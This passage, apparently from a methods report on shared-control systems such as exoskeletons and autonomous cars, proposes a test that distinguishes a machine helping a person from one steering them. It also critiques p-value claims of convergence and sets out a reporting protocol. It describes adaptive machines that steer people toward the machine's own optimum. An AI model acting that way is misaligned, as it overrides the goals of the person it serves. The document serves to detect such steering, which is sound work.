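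### Longer tests and lasting skills

Chasnov and colleagues' experiments took 10 to 14 minutes, and the junction game took about half an hour. These sessions are too short to show whether people later learn to resist the machine, come to rely on it, or stop using it. The drivers who learned to pass an autonomous car whose objective was to slow them down did so only after repeated encounters.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes a design for software engineering that would also suit shared control. The design compares people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. It also tests people without help before and after the assisted session. If a patient moves more accurately with an exoskeleton but no better without it afterwards, the device has helped with the task but not with recovery. Testing the machine alone shows whether the person was contributing anything.

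### Telling help from steering

An experimenter can distinguish a machine that helps a person from one that steers them by giving the person a new target without telling the machine and measuring how far the outcome moves.

In the two-target example, suppose the person's target rises from 1 to 1.2. If the machine minimises only the person's cost, the object moves the full 0.2. At the Nash equilibrium, it moves by 0.095. If the machine uses the policy that steers the person to its own target of 0.6, the object moves by 0.037. Once the machine has adjusted that policy, the object returns to 0.6, where it was before the person's target changed. The experimenter therefore has to measure both straight after the change and after the machine has had time to adapt.

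A small response may mean the machine is enforcing a legitimate safety limit, so it isn't proof of manipulation. The test shows which of the person's goals the machine resists, and the designer then has to justify the resistance.

### "No significant difference" is not convergence

Finding no statistically significant difference between people's behaviour and a predicted equilibrium does not show that people reached it, although studies of shared control often draw that conclusion. A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. The fewer people a study has, the more likely it is to miss a real difference and wrongly report convergence.

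In Chasnov and colleagues' steering experiment, people started near 0.2 and the machine's optimum was zero. The test comparing their final positions with zero gave a p-value of 0.07. The t-statistics in the preprint imply an average final position of about 0.044, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.09, so people may have moved all the way to the machine's optimum or only a little more than halfway.

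The machine's final slope averaged about 0.53 instead of 5/11, and a person's best choice at that slope is 0.03. The researchers' own theory therefore predicts that people had not reached the target, but the test failed to detect the difference.

The sample may also have been smaller than stated. The preprint reports a sample of 20, but a t-statistic of 2.1 would then have a p-value of about 0.05. The reported p-value of 0.07 fits a sample of about ten, as does the ratio between the t-statistics and the effect sizes.

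An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test assumes that the true difference is larger than this margin, and rejects that assumption only if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

For the steering experiment, that interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.08. The test fails with a margin of 0.05 but passes with a margin of 0.1, so the data do show that people moved at least halfway to the machine's optimum. In the experiment with the fastest-adapting machine, the predicted position was 0.2 and the interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.22, so the test passes with a margin of 0.05. The figures appear to count each person's two trials separately, so the true interval is probably wider. The ordinary test found no significant difference in either experiment,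 although the evidence for convergence is much stronger in the second.

The equivalence test can also help plan the next study. With as much variation between people as in the steering experiment, about 16 people would usually be enough to pass at 0.05 if the true average were zero. If it were 0.03, about 70 would be needed. Giving the machine more rounds to finish adapting would take fewer resources than recruiting more people.

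The same caution applies to claims that a machine has no side effects. In the exoskeleton study, the overall test for position error gave a p-value of 0.048, although no two assistance settings differed significantly. The paper reports a statistical power of 0.60 for its tracking comparison, so the comparison would miss a real effect of the assumed size two times in five.

Averages can also hide where individuals stopped. If half of the people stopped at 0.1 and half at −0.1, the average would be exactly at the equilibrium of zero, even though nobody stopped there. Researchers should therefore publish the share of people who ended up within the margin and each person's exact position, not just labels such as "cooperate" and "defect".

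### A protocol for reporting both sides

A study of a shared-control system could deal with most of these problems as follows:

1. **Fix the standards in advance.** Before collecting data, write down how to measure each side's cost, which baselines to use, how much worse off either side may be, and the margin for any claim of equivalence.
2. **Recruit people who have never used the machine.** Tell them that their partner is a machine, as a driver or patient would know. Report how many people dropped out or were excluded, with their results up to that point.
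3. **Compare the machine with simple alternatives.** Where it is safe, test the person alone, the machine alone, the two together, and the person with a basic assistant that supplies a fixed share of the force. Vary the order between people.
4. **Change the person's goal partway through.** Don't tell the machine. Measure how far the outcome follows the new goal, both immediately and after the machine has adapted.
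5. **Bring people back on later days.** Check whether the benefits last, whether people have begun to resist, and how well they perform without the machine.
6. **Let people choose.** Ask for ratings of effort, trust and control, then offer a final trial with the machine, with the basic assistant or alone.
7. **Publish the two sides next to each other.** Give the person's and the machine's results against every baseline, with confidence intervals and the spread between individuals. Report forces and task errors separately. If a combined score is necessary, state the exchange rate and show at what rate the ranking would change.
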